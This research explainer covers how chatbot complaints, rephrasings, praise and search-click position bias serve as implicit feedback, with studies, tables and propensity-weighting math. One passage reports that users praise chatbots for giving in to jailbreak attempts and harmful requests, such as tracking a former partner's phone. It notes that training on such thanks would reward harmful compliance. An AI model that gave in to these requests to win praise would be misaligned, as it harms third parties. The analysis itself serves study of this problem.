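Random assignment addresses that problem. Suppose an operator gives half of the people who ask about ibuprofen an answer that opens with the kidney warning, and the other half an answer that closes with it. A week later, 2 percent of the first group and 6 percent of the second say they took the drug despite a kidney condition. If people in both groups were equally likely to reply and to report accurately, moving the warning to the end raised the rate of risky use by 4 percentage points. This difference could exist even if both groups read for the same 40 seconds and left in the same way. The operator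 would still know only the average effect, not which users would have avoided the drug if they had seen the warning first.

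## Rephrasing: what complaints in public chat logs show

Many dissatisfied users stay and rephrase their question or tell the chatbot what was wrong. These messages give an operator more information than reading time or a departure, because the user has written something about the answer.

### Asking again in search and voice assistants

*Beyond Clicks* (Hassan, Shi and colleagues, 2013) describes a searcher who looked for news of an accident in Greenfield, Minnesota, opened a result and stayed for 36 seconds. The 30-second rule would count the visit as a success. But the page was about an accident two years earlier, and the searcher soon typed a longer, more detailed query.

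Cases like this led the researchers to a simple rule that a similar query within about five minutes means the first one failed. They tested more refined versions on about 6,000 pairs of queries that judges had labeled. A model that compared the two queries and ignored clicks was right about satisfaction 79 percent of the time, against 56 percent for the 30-second rule. When it predicted dissatisfaction, it was right 97.6 percent of the time, but it missed about a third of the dissatisfied searches. The judges could see the second query when they labeled the first, which probably made rewording look like a better signal than it is. Similar queries can also cause false alarms, because someone who looks up the heights of several celebrities types a string of them and may be happy with every answer.

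Amazon went further and used rephrasings to repair requests. Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, give the example of a customer who asks for the band Imagine Dragons, but Alexa, the company's voice assistant, transcribes the name as "maj and dragons". Some customers give up, and others repeat the request more clearly. The researchers used three months of logs to estimate which rewordings customers tried after each request and how often each one led to success. If another wording was more likely to succeed, Alexa silently substituted it the next time anyone made the original request. In a live test, this reduced failures by more than 30 percent, and about 12 rewrites improved the result for every one that worsened it.

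The system counted a session as successful if it found no sign of failure, such as a customer saying "stop" or leaving after an error message. It could therefore learn from people who had settled for something else. It turned requests for Lil Wayne's "Carter Five" into requests for "Carter Four", probably because customers who couldn't get the newer album had asked for the older one. The rewrites also changed the customer behavior that the system later learned from. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), also from Amazon, reports that ignoring this led to errors over time.

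### Five reactions to an answer

Chatbot users can explain what they want in more detail than searchers can. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sorted users' comments on the previous answer into five kinds. One of them read 300 conversations to see how common each kind was. After offensive and non-English conversations were removed, 223 remained, and 77 of these contained a total of 101 such comments. The examples in this table are invented to show how the ibuprofen user might phrase each kind.

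| Reaction | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "I meant together with my blood-pressure tablets." | 37 |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, I asked about ibuprofen, not aspirin." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure? How long is a few days?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Great, thanks!" | 9 |

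All feedback except praise counts as negative, although a request for clarification may only mean that the answer was too short. Some follow-ups only look like complaints. In one conversation, a user asked how the chatbot worked, and it replied that it was a language model trained on a large amount of text. The user then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The language model that the researchers used to find feedback labeled this a request for clarification. The researchers considered it a new question, but they call many such cases debatable.

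The scheme has no category for an error that the user doesn't react to. An earlier scheme had one, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped it because applying it requires knowing that the answer was wrong. They report that in 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, earlier annotators marked 48 errors but found only 11 reactions to them, which suggests that the scheme misses many errors. But people may have expected little of a chatbot then, and today's users seem to object more readily.

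### How often users complain, and whether software can tell

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) applied the same scheme to two public collections of chat logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M (LMSYS) comes from a website where people try out and compare chatbots. WildChat, which is closer to everyday use, comes from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations.

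The researchers read 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat, and labeled every user message after the first. Two of them labeled about half of the conversations separately. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 for the exact category. Human readers can thus recognize a complaint fairly reliably, but they agree less on what kind it is.

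In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onward. In LMSYS the figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. Most of the feedback was negative. The LMSYS numbers are too high to be typical, because Liu and colleagues reused conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. Liu and colleagues chose the WildChat conversations at random, but 34 is a small sample. Their definition of feedback is also broad, and one of their examples is a user who asks for a label on the y-axis of a plot. Anyone writing a fifth message probably wants something more, but that doesn't mean the earlier answers were bad.

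A million conversations are too many to read by hand, so the researchers also tested whether GPT-4o-mini could find the feedback. It found only 36 percent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged were false positives.

Newer models can probably do better. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 label user behavior in WildChat. The two models' agreement was 0.61 on whether a user had repeated a request and 0.70 on whether a user had corrected the assistant, which is close to what Liu and colleagues achieved by hand. Two models can share a mistake, so agreement doesn't prove the labels are right. Still, detecting a complaint or compliment looks easier than determining what it shows about the answer.

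### Praise for compliance

Liu and colleagues found a reason to be careful with praise, even though "great, thanks" seems less ambiguous than a repeated request. From each collection, they took 1,000 user requests that came just before praise, 1,000 that came just before a complaint, and 1,000 at random. They scored all 6,000 with Perspective API, which estimates how toxic a text is. In both collections, the requests that came before praise were slightly more toxic than the rest. In the examples the researchers read, users tended to praise the chatbot for going along with inappropriate requests.

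They also scored the requests for quality, using criteria such as whether a request was specific and whether it required problem-solving. In LMSYS, requests that led to praise averaged 0.18, compared with 0.31 for random requests. Many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to jailbreak the chatbot, or talk it out of its safety rules, and users praised it to encourage it to continue with a harmful task. Such praise is weak evidence that the previous response was good. In WildChat, requests that led to praise scored slightly above average, mainly because more of them called for creativity.

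The toxicity result is weaker evidence than it may appear. The difference was small, and the scores measure how the request was worded, not how much harm the answer could do. A polite request for instructions to track a former partner's phone would probably score low, while a request to make a villain's insults nastier might score high. Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to find the praise, and in the conversations they had labeled by hand, only about a quarter of the messages it marked as praise were praise. If its mistakes were random, they would hide part of any true difference, so the true difference could be larger than the one reported. But the mistakes may not be random. The researchers also did not count how many of the praised answers were harmful.

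Still, the explanation is plausible given what these users want. Someone who asks how to track a former partner's phone and receives working instructions has good reason to say thanks. An operator who trained a chatbot to produce more of the answers that users thank it for would also be training it to help with requests like this.

Refusals create the opposite problem. Fewer than 3 percent of the answers that Liu and colleagues sampled were refusals, and these were about as common before complaints as elsewhere, so most complaints are about something else. But users dislike refusals when they do occur. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) compared cases where a model refused a request with cases where the same model answered a nearly identical one. This comparison isolates the effect of the refusal, provided that the cases don't differ in other ways. In seven of 13 combinations of model and dataset,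 a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. In one of these, for GPT-3.5, the estimated effect was an increase in messages after a refusal, though the estimate was very uncertain. Kireyev attributes it to users who retried the refused request.

Those users rephrase after a safe response and thank the AI if they eventually get a harmful one. An operator who treated rephrasing as a sign of harm and thanks as a sign of safety would misclassify both responses.

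Researchers often remove such conversations before analyzing the logs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) discarded offensive conversations, and Potts and Sudhof excluded explicit requests and jailbreak attempts. Praise is probably a better sign of a good answer in the remaining conversations than in the full logs.

### Learning from complaints: the mixed results

A complaint often contains information about how to improve the answer, so Liu and colleagues tested whether a model could use it. For each answer that a user had complained about, GPT-4o-mini wrote two replacements, one from the original request alone and one after also seeing the rejected answer and the complaint. A reward model, which predicts how good a response is, then compared the two.

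When the reward model was given only the original request, it scored the replacement that used the complaint above the one written without it in 19 percent of LMSYS cases and 9 percent of WildChat cases. This is unsurprising because the complaint often added a wish that the request had not mentioned. When the model was also given the complaint, the figures rose to 48 and 44 percent, so using the complaint still gave no advantage.

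The researchers also trained two small language models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. These are the scores for training on WildChat:

| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
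|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints, written without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three kinds of training, training on answers that used the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench but the worst on WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. Training on LMSYS produced the same pattern on WildBench, but on MT-Bench only Vicuna benefited from the complaints. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely.

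### The reply: complaints help, and judges miss it

Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that the complaints were useful and the grading was at fault. In their experiment with planted errors, a model spoiled good answers to 500 technical questions in four ways each: swapping cause and effect, removing a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, and reversing a piece of logic. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts would delete every account because its condition was removed. People checked 64 of the spoiled answers and confirmed that 92 percent were wrong.

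The large revising model was Gemini 3 Flash, and the small one was Qwen3-8B. The simulated complaint explained how to fix the error. Both models also revised 1,000 answers that real users had complained about. Another model judged whether each revision had dealt with the problem.

| Answers | Revising model | Repaired without the complaint | Repaired with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
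| Planted errors | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints | Small | 26% | 53% |

The paper's more detailed results instead give 49.2 and 80.8 percent for the small model and planted errors. The gain is more than 30 points with either set of figures.

Much of this gain depended on the user knowing the solution. When the user only said that the answer was wrong, the complaint added 3.4 points for the large model and 10.3 for the small one. In the 2024 sample, users pointed out an error and supplied a correction in only 18 of the 101 reactions. The ibuprofen user probably couldn't have supplied a correction, because a user who knew the drug was risky for weak kidneys wouldn't have needed the warning.

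The LLM judge, which was not shown the complaint, often failed to choose the only revision that had removed a planted error. It did worse with real complaints. When only the revision that used the complaint had addressed it, the judge chose that revision 34 percent of the time for the large model and 54 percent for the small one.

In an easier test, where the original answer and the spoiled copy were nearly identical apart from the planted error, the judge chose the original at least 96 percent of the time. It had trouble when the answers also differed in other ways. In revisions made without a complaint, a larger share of the changes were to tone, length and formatting, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge was favoring polish.

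The paper also found that models are worse at judging errors they cannot fix. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions by the small model, where only one revision in each pair had removed the error. It chose correctly 87.7 percent of the time when it had been able to repair the original error by itself, and 72.2 percent when it had needed the complaint. This is probably the paper's most useful result for anyone looking for harm, because it suggests that complaints are most valuable for errors that automatic grading is likely to miss.

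### What the two papers disagree about

Evidence from real conversations is much weaker than evidence from planted errors. The test used only the 47.9 percent of real complaints that should apply to everyone. Liu and colleagues did not filter their complaints this way, which may explain part of the difference between the papers.

For real complaints, nobody had established that the original answer was wrong, so "repaired" means only that the revision did what the user asked. A model that has read the complaint has an advantage on that test. It could even pass by giving in to a mistaken user, like the student who insists that a faulty proof is correct. The verdicts on real complaints are also doubtful. When people checked a sample of verdicts, agreement (kappa) was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints. In some cases where the judge seemed to choose the wrong revision,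 the repair verdict may have been wrong instead.

Both papers find that a model can use a complaint to write something closer to what the user asked for. But an automatic grader sometimes prefers an answer written without the complaint. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the complaint did not help, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues take it as a sign that the grader failed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right about planted errors, because the correct answer is known. For real complaints, neither side has shown that it is right. Someone who knows the subject would have to check the answers, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that people struggled to compare such long and technical ones.

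A 2024 comparison gives some further reason to distrust the reward model that Liu and colleagues used. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used it to compare two small models before and after training on praised answers. A human annotator preferred the trained versions 69 and 81.5 percent of the time, but the reward model scored them higher only 48 and 60 percent of the time. The reward model's errors don't account for the training results, because GPT-4 graded those. GPT-4 may have the same bias toward polish, but the 2026 paper tested revisions and trained no models.

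Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) have since had more success with training. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, they used about 14,000 WildChat conversations and no rewritten answers. Their method calculates how likely the model would have been to write each word of its answer if it had already seen the user's next message. Training then makes a word less likely if seeing the message lowers its probability, and more likely if seeing it raises that probability. In their example, a user asks for only YES or NO, gets "YES, water is wet" and objects. The method penalizes the extra words and keeps the "YES".

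One model, Qwen3-8B, improved on all five tests. Its instruction-following score rose from 83.9 to 85.0, and its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test rose from 62.5 to 63.3. The gains are small, but neither of these tests needs an LLM judge, so a judge's preference for polished answers can't explain them. A smaller model improved on some tests but lost 1.2 points on difficult technical requests.

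Models seem able to learn from what users write next, at least with the right method, but that doesn't necessarily make them less harmful. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, their training increases the reward of the user who is writing. This is desirable for the user who asked for YES or NO, but not for the one trying to track a former partner.

### Which harms a complaint can reveal

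Complaints can reveal harmful errors that users notice and report before the conversation ends. This is most likely where users can check the answer themselves. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 look for failures of any kind in 100,000 WildChat conversations. Among the ten most common subjects, visible reactions to failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and often know the field. A program that deletes the wrong accounts will draw a complaint once somebody runs it, but the accounts may already be lost.

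Users reacted visibly in only 12 percent of the conversations that contained a failure. In another 9 percent they reacted to some problems but not others, and in 79 percent they gave no sign. Many of these users sent only one message, so they had no chance to complain later. In conversations with several user messages, users gave no sign 50 percent of the time, which is a fairer measure of how often people don't react to a failure. Most of these failures were probably harmless, and a language model assigned the labels.

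When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the requests from those conversations to newer models, the failure rate fell from 41.7 percent to below 10 percent. They report that most of the remaining failures are still invisible, but no user replied to the new answers, so the test can't show which failures people would have noticed.

Like departures, complaints can't reveal an error that the user believes. They also don't reveal harm that appears only after the conversation, unless the user comes back to report it. A user who wants a harmful answer may thank the chatbot for it when someone else suffers the harm. Users also complain about refusals and unwelcome truths, so a high complaint rate doesn't show that a chatbot is doing harm.

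However, one person's complaint can reveal harm to others who noticed nothing. If a chatbot gives the same incomplete answer about ibuprofen to 1,000 people with weak kidneys, one of them may be a nurse who objects. The operator can ask a pharmacist whether the nurse is right, then search for the other 999 conversations, in which nothing looks unusual. Alexa's repairs worked in a similar way, since customers who tried again supplied the fix for those who had given up. But this requires at least one user who recognizes the problem and objects. People who ask how to track a former partner's phone may never object, because they all want the instructions to work.

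## Position bias in ranked search results and how it is corrected

Users can complain only about problems they notice, just as they can click only on results they notice. Search engineers can partly correct for overlooked results because a user's chance of seeing a result depends heavily on its position, which the search engine controls.

### Eye-tracking and swapped results

*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) reports an eye-tracking study of Cornell University students who used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. The 29 students with usable recordings looked at the first and second results almost equally often, but they clicked the first far more often. They paid much less attention to results they had to scroll to see.

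The first result may have been better. To test this, the researchers recruited 22 more students and secretly changed the order of Google's results for some of them. One group saw the usual order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw all the results on the page in reverse order. When asked afterward, none of the students had suspected anything. Judges then compared how promising the titles and summaries looked. This table counts the pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

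| Order shown | More promising result | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's | First | 19 | 1 |
| Google's | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

In *Evaluating Accuracy of Implicit Feedback in Web Search* (Joachims et al., 2007), students picked the more promising of the top two results more often when it came first. In Google's order, they picked it 19 times out of 20 when it came first and 2 times out of 7 when it came second. With the top two swapped, they picked it 15 times out of 16 and 7 times out of 17. These are small numbers, but Joachims and colleagues calculated that if position made no difference, gaps this large would occur only about three times in a thousand.

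Relevance also affected which results students clicked. Students who saw the reversed page looked further down, and the average rank of the results they clicked was 4.03, compared with 2.66 for the usual order. The judges rated these results as less relevant than the ones students clicked in the usual order. A click therefore shows that a result looked better than the alternatives the user saw, all of which may have been poor.

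In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell, Taylor and colleagues (2008) altered the rankings of a major search engine and tested several explanations for the resulting clicks. The idea that some users click the top result whatever it is fit the data badly, as did the idea that attention fades steadily down the page. For the top few ranks, the best fit was a "cascade" model, in which users read from the top and leave as soon as they see a worthwhile result. If that model is right, a good first result keeps people from seeing the second, an effect the simple click model rules out.

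### Position bias and trust bias

In the 2005 paper, "trust bias" refers to clicks that a high-ranked result gets because users trust the search engine's ranking, rather than because they never looked at the results below it.

In the eye-tracking results, students looked at the top two results about equally often, which seems to favor trust as the explanation. But students who clicked the first result had looked at the second beforehand only 57 percent of the time. In many of the other cases, they may have taken the first acceptable result without comparing, as in the cascade model. The 2005 paper concluded that users trusted Google's ranking, but the 2007 paper offers this only as a conjecture.

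*In Google we trust*, by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, drew the stronger conclusion, but it adds little independent support because it shared the same design and several of the same researchers. A later eye-tracking study gives its finding in its title, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*.

People's stated trust doesn't follow rank so closely. In three experiments with Covid-19 queries, *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) asked participants to click a result and then rate how trustworthy some of the results seemed. Ratings of accurate information were unrelated to rank, and participants strongly distrusted misinformation even near the top of the page. So people may choose a high result without trusting it more than the rest. The distrust of misinformation may not extend to other topics, because many people had already heard a good deal about Covid-19.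 The ibuprofen user had no similar reason to suspect that a warning about kidneys was missing.

### Weighting each click

An early remedy compared each clicked result with the results skipped above it. If a user skips the second result and clicks the third, the third probably looked better, because the user had probably seen both. Joachims and colleagues found that preferences inferred this way matched those of judges 80.8 percent of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5 percent of the time. But this method can only favor a lower result over a higher one. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, note that a ranking system trained on such preferences tends to reverse the list.

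Their own remedy, inverse propensity weighting, divides each click by its propensity, which here is the probability that the user looked at the result. To see why this works, take one user and one result. Let r be 1 if the user would click the result on seeing it, and 0 otherwise. Let e be 1 if the user looks at it, and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of looking. The user clicks only if both r and e are 1, so the click c equals e × r. Now replace c with c / p and take its average, written E, over the chance that the user looks:

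E[c / p] = E[e] × r / p

E[c / p] = p × r / p = r

The weighted click is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average. Averaging it over many users gives P(relevant), the part of the click model that a search engine needs.

Suppose that 1,000 people search for the same thing. All of them look at the first result and half look at the second.

| | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
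| Users who look at it | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share of those users who click | 30% | 50% |
| Clicks | 300 | 250 |
| Weight per click | 1 / 1.0 = 1 | 1 / 0.5 = 2 |
| Weighted clicks | 300 | 500 |

Ranking the results by raw clicks puts them in the wrong order, which weighting the clicks corrects. Dividing the weighted clicks by 1,000 gives the true rates of 0.3 and 0.5.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel train a ranking system by penalizing it for placing clicked results low and multiplying each penalty by the click's weight. A click at a position that one user in ten looks at has a weight of ten. The method can learn from queries that occur only once, and it doesn't require knowing whether users saw the results they did not click.

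The proof requires p to be above zero for every relevant result, and p can depend only on what the operator has recorded. Position alone may not be enough to estimate p. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *InfoRank* that cautious shoppers look further down a list, especially when the items are expensive.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel prove that, with enough data, weighted clicks identify the best ranking system even if users sometimes click irrelevant results. The proof assumes that users are more likely to click a relevant result they look at than an irrelevant one. In their simulations, weighting helped even when 59.8 percent of clicks were on irrelevant results.

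Inferring harm from complaints would similarly require that users who read a response be more likely to complain if it was harmful than if it was harmless. The opposite is true of people who complain about refusals and say thanks for dangerous instructions. Weighting their reactions would still leave refusals ranked as more harmful than dangerous instructions, and more data would only make an operator more confident in that ranking.

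### Why trust needs a different correction

Dividing clicks by the probability that users looked at a result corrects for results that users never saw, but it may not correct for clicks that a result gets only because it is at the top. Suppose, in the example above, that 40 percent of the users who would otherwise reject the first result click it because they trust the ranking. The first result now gets 300 + 0.4 × 700 = 580 clicks. Its weight is still 1, so it has more weighted clicks than the second result's 500, even though fewer users want the first result.

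*When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proposes an affine correction, which subtracts one number from the click rate and divides the result by another. In the example, the first result's click rate is 0.4 + 0.6 × P(relevant) = 0.58. Subtracting 0.4 and dividing by 0.6 gives 0.3, the correct value. The operator has to know both numbers, and learning how often people click something they don't want is harder than learning where they look.

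### The cost of small propensities

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a particular sample. *Model-based Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the variance, or how widely the estimate scatters. For a single result that every user who sees it would click, the formula reduces to (1 − p) / p, where p is the share of users who look at the result and is known exactly. The variance is 1 when half of users look, 9 when one in ten looks, and 99 when one in a hundred looks. An operator would need 99 times as many searches to make the last estimate as precise as the first.

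Suppose 1,000 people search and only 1 percent of them look at a certain result. Each click on it then counts as 100 clicks, so a single extra click raises the estimated share of interested users by 10 percentage points.

A common compromise is clipping, which raises every propensity below some threshold, such as 0.1, to that threshold. This makes the estimate somewhat biased but much less variable. In simulations by Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, unclipped weighting did worse than ignoring position bias when there were few clicks. With more clicks, the system that ignored the bias hardly improved, while the weighted one came close to a system trained on complete human ratings.

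Wrong propensities also distort estimates of relevance. If 10 percent of users look at a result and the operator assumes 5 percent, the result will seem twice as relevant as it is. If the operator assumes 20 percent, it will seem half as relevant. In the simulations, overestimating the propensities of rarely seen positions did little damage, but underestimating them could do a lot.

Luo and colleagues try to reduce the variance by training a model to predict how users would click on lists nobody has seen. They then use weighted real clicks to correct the model's mistakes.

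### How to find the propensities

Search engine operators usually can't track users' eyes, but they can change the order of results. The most direct way to measure position bias is to show some users the results in random order, although this makes the search engine much worse for those users. Every result then appears equally often in every position, so differences in clicks between positions are due to position.

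Swapping two results does less damage. Suppose 20 percent of users click a result at rank 1, and 5 percent click it when the engine swaps it with the result at rank 4. Because the result is the same, rank 4 must have a quarter of the propensity of rank 1. The operator needs only this ratio, since multiplying every propensity by the same number doesn't change which results score higher.

Some operators estimate the effect of position from ranking changes that have already happened instead of running new experiments, a method called intervention harvesting. Search engines often test several ranking systems at once, so the same page may appear at rank 2 for some users and rank 5 for others who typed the same query. However, the changes may not be random. If an engine moves a page about storms to the top on the day of a storm, people will click it more partly because they want it more, and the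 operator would overestimate the effect of position.

### A live test on arXiv

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel tested their method on the search engine of arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers. For seven days, the engine swapped the top result with one at a randomly chosen rank from 1 to 21. The lowest propensity they estimated was about 12% of rank 1's, so no click needed an extreme weight. They trained two ranking systems on the same 21 days of clicks, one with weights and one without.

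To compare two systems, the researchers mixed the results of both into a single list and recorded which system's results users clicked more. The weighted system won against arXiv's existing hand-tuned system on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. Against the system trained on unweighted clicks, it won on 95, lost on 60 and tied on 102. Neither difference is plausibly due to chance.

This is good evidence that weighting can help outside simulations, even with only about 7,000 clicks. But because the test compared the systems by users' clicks, it shows that the weighted system's results looked better to people, not that the papers were more useful.

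### The replication on Baidu's data

Baidu has released a much larger data set, with 1.2 billion search sessions and a separate collection of results that experts rated for relevance. Baidu's researchers found that four correction methods did no better overall than ignoring position bias. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons to doubt this finding. Putting the results in random order scored higher than any of the original systems, and one of the methods used position estimates that did not come from Baidu's data.

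Hager and colleagues cleaned the data and trained new systems on about 1.8 million sessions. They measured how well each system predicted clicks, and also how well it ranked results for 6,985 queries with expert ratings. The ranking score gives more credit for putting relevant results near the top. These are the scores for systems that judge each result separately, along with two simple comparisons:

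| Method | Error in predicting clicks (lower is better) | Ranking score from expert ratings (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.221 | 7.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.214 | 7.44 |
| Two-tower model | 0.213 | 7.64 |
| RegressionEM | 0.215 | 7.66 |
| BM25 | Not applicable | 9.54 |
| Random order | 0.944 | 6.69 |

The two-tower model learns one score for the position and another for the result, then adds them. RegressionEM alternates between estimating which results users looked at and which they found relevant. Both methods improved click prediction, as did weighting. But weighting made the ranking slightly worse, and the other two improved it too little to rule out chance.

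Other choices made much more difference. Training an uncorrected system to compare results with one another raised its ranking score from 7.55 to 8.23. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores how well the words on a page match the query, beat every system trained on clicks, including those that received the BM25 score as an input.

Four ways of estimating position bias among Baidu's users gave similar answers, and all showed a strong preference for the top results, so a lack of position bias doesn't explain the failure. A more likely cause is that the training data contained only the top ten results for each query, while the experts had also rated pages from much further down. Only 12.7 percent of the rated queries appeared in the training data. The logging policy, which is the ranking system that decided what users saw while the data were collected, was also already good, which may have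 left little to learn. Users and experts may also want different things.

The arXiv and Baidu results are compatible. Correcting for position improved a click-based measure in both studies, but only the Baidu study checked the rankings against expert ratings, and by that measure the benefit mostly disappeared. Hager and colleagues caution that one search engine cannot represent all search engines, and the arXiv study had the advantage of deliberate random swaps. Still, a chatbot operator who corrects thumbs-up ratings for some bias, and then predicts them better, has not shown that the answers are any better. Someone other than the users would have to judge the answers. To learn about harm, that person would have to look for it, and neither study did.

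### What counts as position in a chatbot

The nearest equivalent to a list of search results is a row of suggested follow-up questions. An operator could easily shuffle these questions and use swaps to estimate how much each position affects clicks. Borrowing the estimates from search would be a mistake because layouts differ. For example, Kang and colleagues cite research on image search, where results appear in a grid and users favor the middle.

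When a chatbot shows two answers and asks which is better, position means left or right. The operator can assign sides at random without making the service worse for users. Each answer then appears on the left about half the time, so any advantage of that side cancels out over many comparisons, with no need to weight the data.

In a long answer, a passage's position is how far down it appears. The operator could vary the order of independent paragraphs, such as descriptions of five hotels, but not the steps of a recipe. It would also be hard to justify moving an important safety warning to the end just to measure how many people miss it.

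Weighting is also less useful here for estimating harm. Suppose that 90 percent of users read the first paragraph and 30 percent read the last, and each contains an error. The first error draws 9 complaints per 1,000 users and the last draws 6. Dividing by the share of readers gives 10 and 20 complaints per 1,000 readers, so people who read the last error are twice as likely to complain. But three times as many people read the first error, and it may well do more harm in total. For a safety warning, the users at risk are those who don't read it. An operator estimating harm needs to account for how many people saw each passage, and weighting removes that difference.

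Turn number in a conversation is also a kind of position, but an operator can't shuffle it because the fifth answer depends on the first four. The fifth answer also reaches only people who did not leave earlier. An operator can randomly choose which of two models writes the fifth answer and compare people's reactions, but the comparison only covers those who get that far.

A chatbot usually shows each user one answer, always in the same place. If every answer is equally likely to be seen, dividing each answer's reactions by that probability doesn't change how the answers rank. The operator can still compare answers by randomly assigning them to users, as the study of companion chatbots did with replies to goodbyes.

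A similar correction for harm would need the probability that a user notices the harm, which depends mainly on the error itself. Moving an answer around the screen won't show how often people recognize a dangerous omission about ibuprofen. If one affected user in 1,000 recognizes it and complains, each complaint has to count 1,000 times, which makes the estimate very noisy. If nobody recognizes it, the probability is zero and there are no complaints to weight.

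## When clicks cannot separate relevance from position

Swapping two search results shows how much their positions matter, but some systems never swap results. Suppose a search engine always shows a certain page at rank 2, and 25 percent of searchers click it. Perhaps half of the searchers look at the result and half of those find it worth clicking, or perhaps all of them look and a quarter find it worth clicking. The share of searchers who look could be anything from 25 to 100 percent, however many searches the log contains.

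The difference matters for the ranking. Suppose everyone looks at rank 1, and 40 percent click the page there. The engine should move the page at rank 2 up if it appeals to half of the people who see it, but leave it where it is if it appeals to a quarter of them.

A random swap, as described earlier, can settle the question. If 50 percent of searchers click the page when it is at rank 1, its relevance is 0.5, so half of searchers must look at rank 2. The operator can then also work out the relevance of every other page the engine has shown at rank 2, including pages it never moved.

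### When relevance is identifiable

Formally, a model is identifiable if two different sets of parameter values never produce the same distribution of observable data. For the click model, let r(x) be the relevance of item x, and let o(t) be the chance that a user looks at position t. Let r′ and o′ be another set of values that fits the clicks equally well:

r(x) × o(t) = r′(x) × o′(t), for every item x and position t that occur together in the log

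Relevance is identifiable if this equation forces r and r′ to be the same.

Clicks alone can never determine the exact values of relevance, because halving every examination rate and doubling every relevance leaves their products unchanged, as long as no relevance exceeds 1. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiability Matters*, therefore use a weaker standard. They call relevance identifiable if any two sets of relevance values, r and r′, that fit the clicks equally well satisfy r(x) = C × r′(x), with the same positive number C for every item. This is enough to rank items but not to estimate a rate. An operator might learn that readers of one answer are three times as likely to complain as readers of another, but not whether the rates are 3 and 1 percent or 30 and 10 percent.

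Swaps help only if they link the right positions. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, gives an example in which a search engine shows four items in two different orders, with these click rates:

| | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | A: 90% | B: 64% | C: 40% | D: 5% |
| Second order | B: 80% | A: 72% | D: 20% | C: 10% |

If everyone looks at rank 1, A's relevance is 0.9 and B's is 0.8. Users click B only 64 percent of the time at rank 2, so 80 percent of them must look there (0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8). A's click rates give the same figure.

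C and D, however, only trade places with each other. C gets twice as many clicks as D at either rank, so it is twice as relevant, but the clicks don't determine how relevant either one is. If 80 percent of users look at rank 3, C has a relevance of 0.5 and belongs below A and B. If 40 percent look, C has a relevance of 1 and belongs at the top. To find out which is true, the engine would have to show C or D at one of the first two ranks.

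### The graph test

Chen and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general test. They draw a graph with a dot for each position and join two positions with a line if at least one item has appeared at both. Relevance is identifiable, up to the factor C, if and only if the graph is connected, meaning that you can get from any position to any other along the lines.

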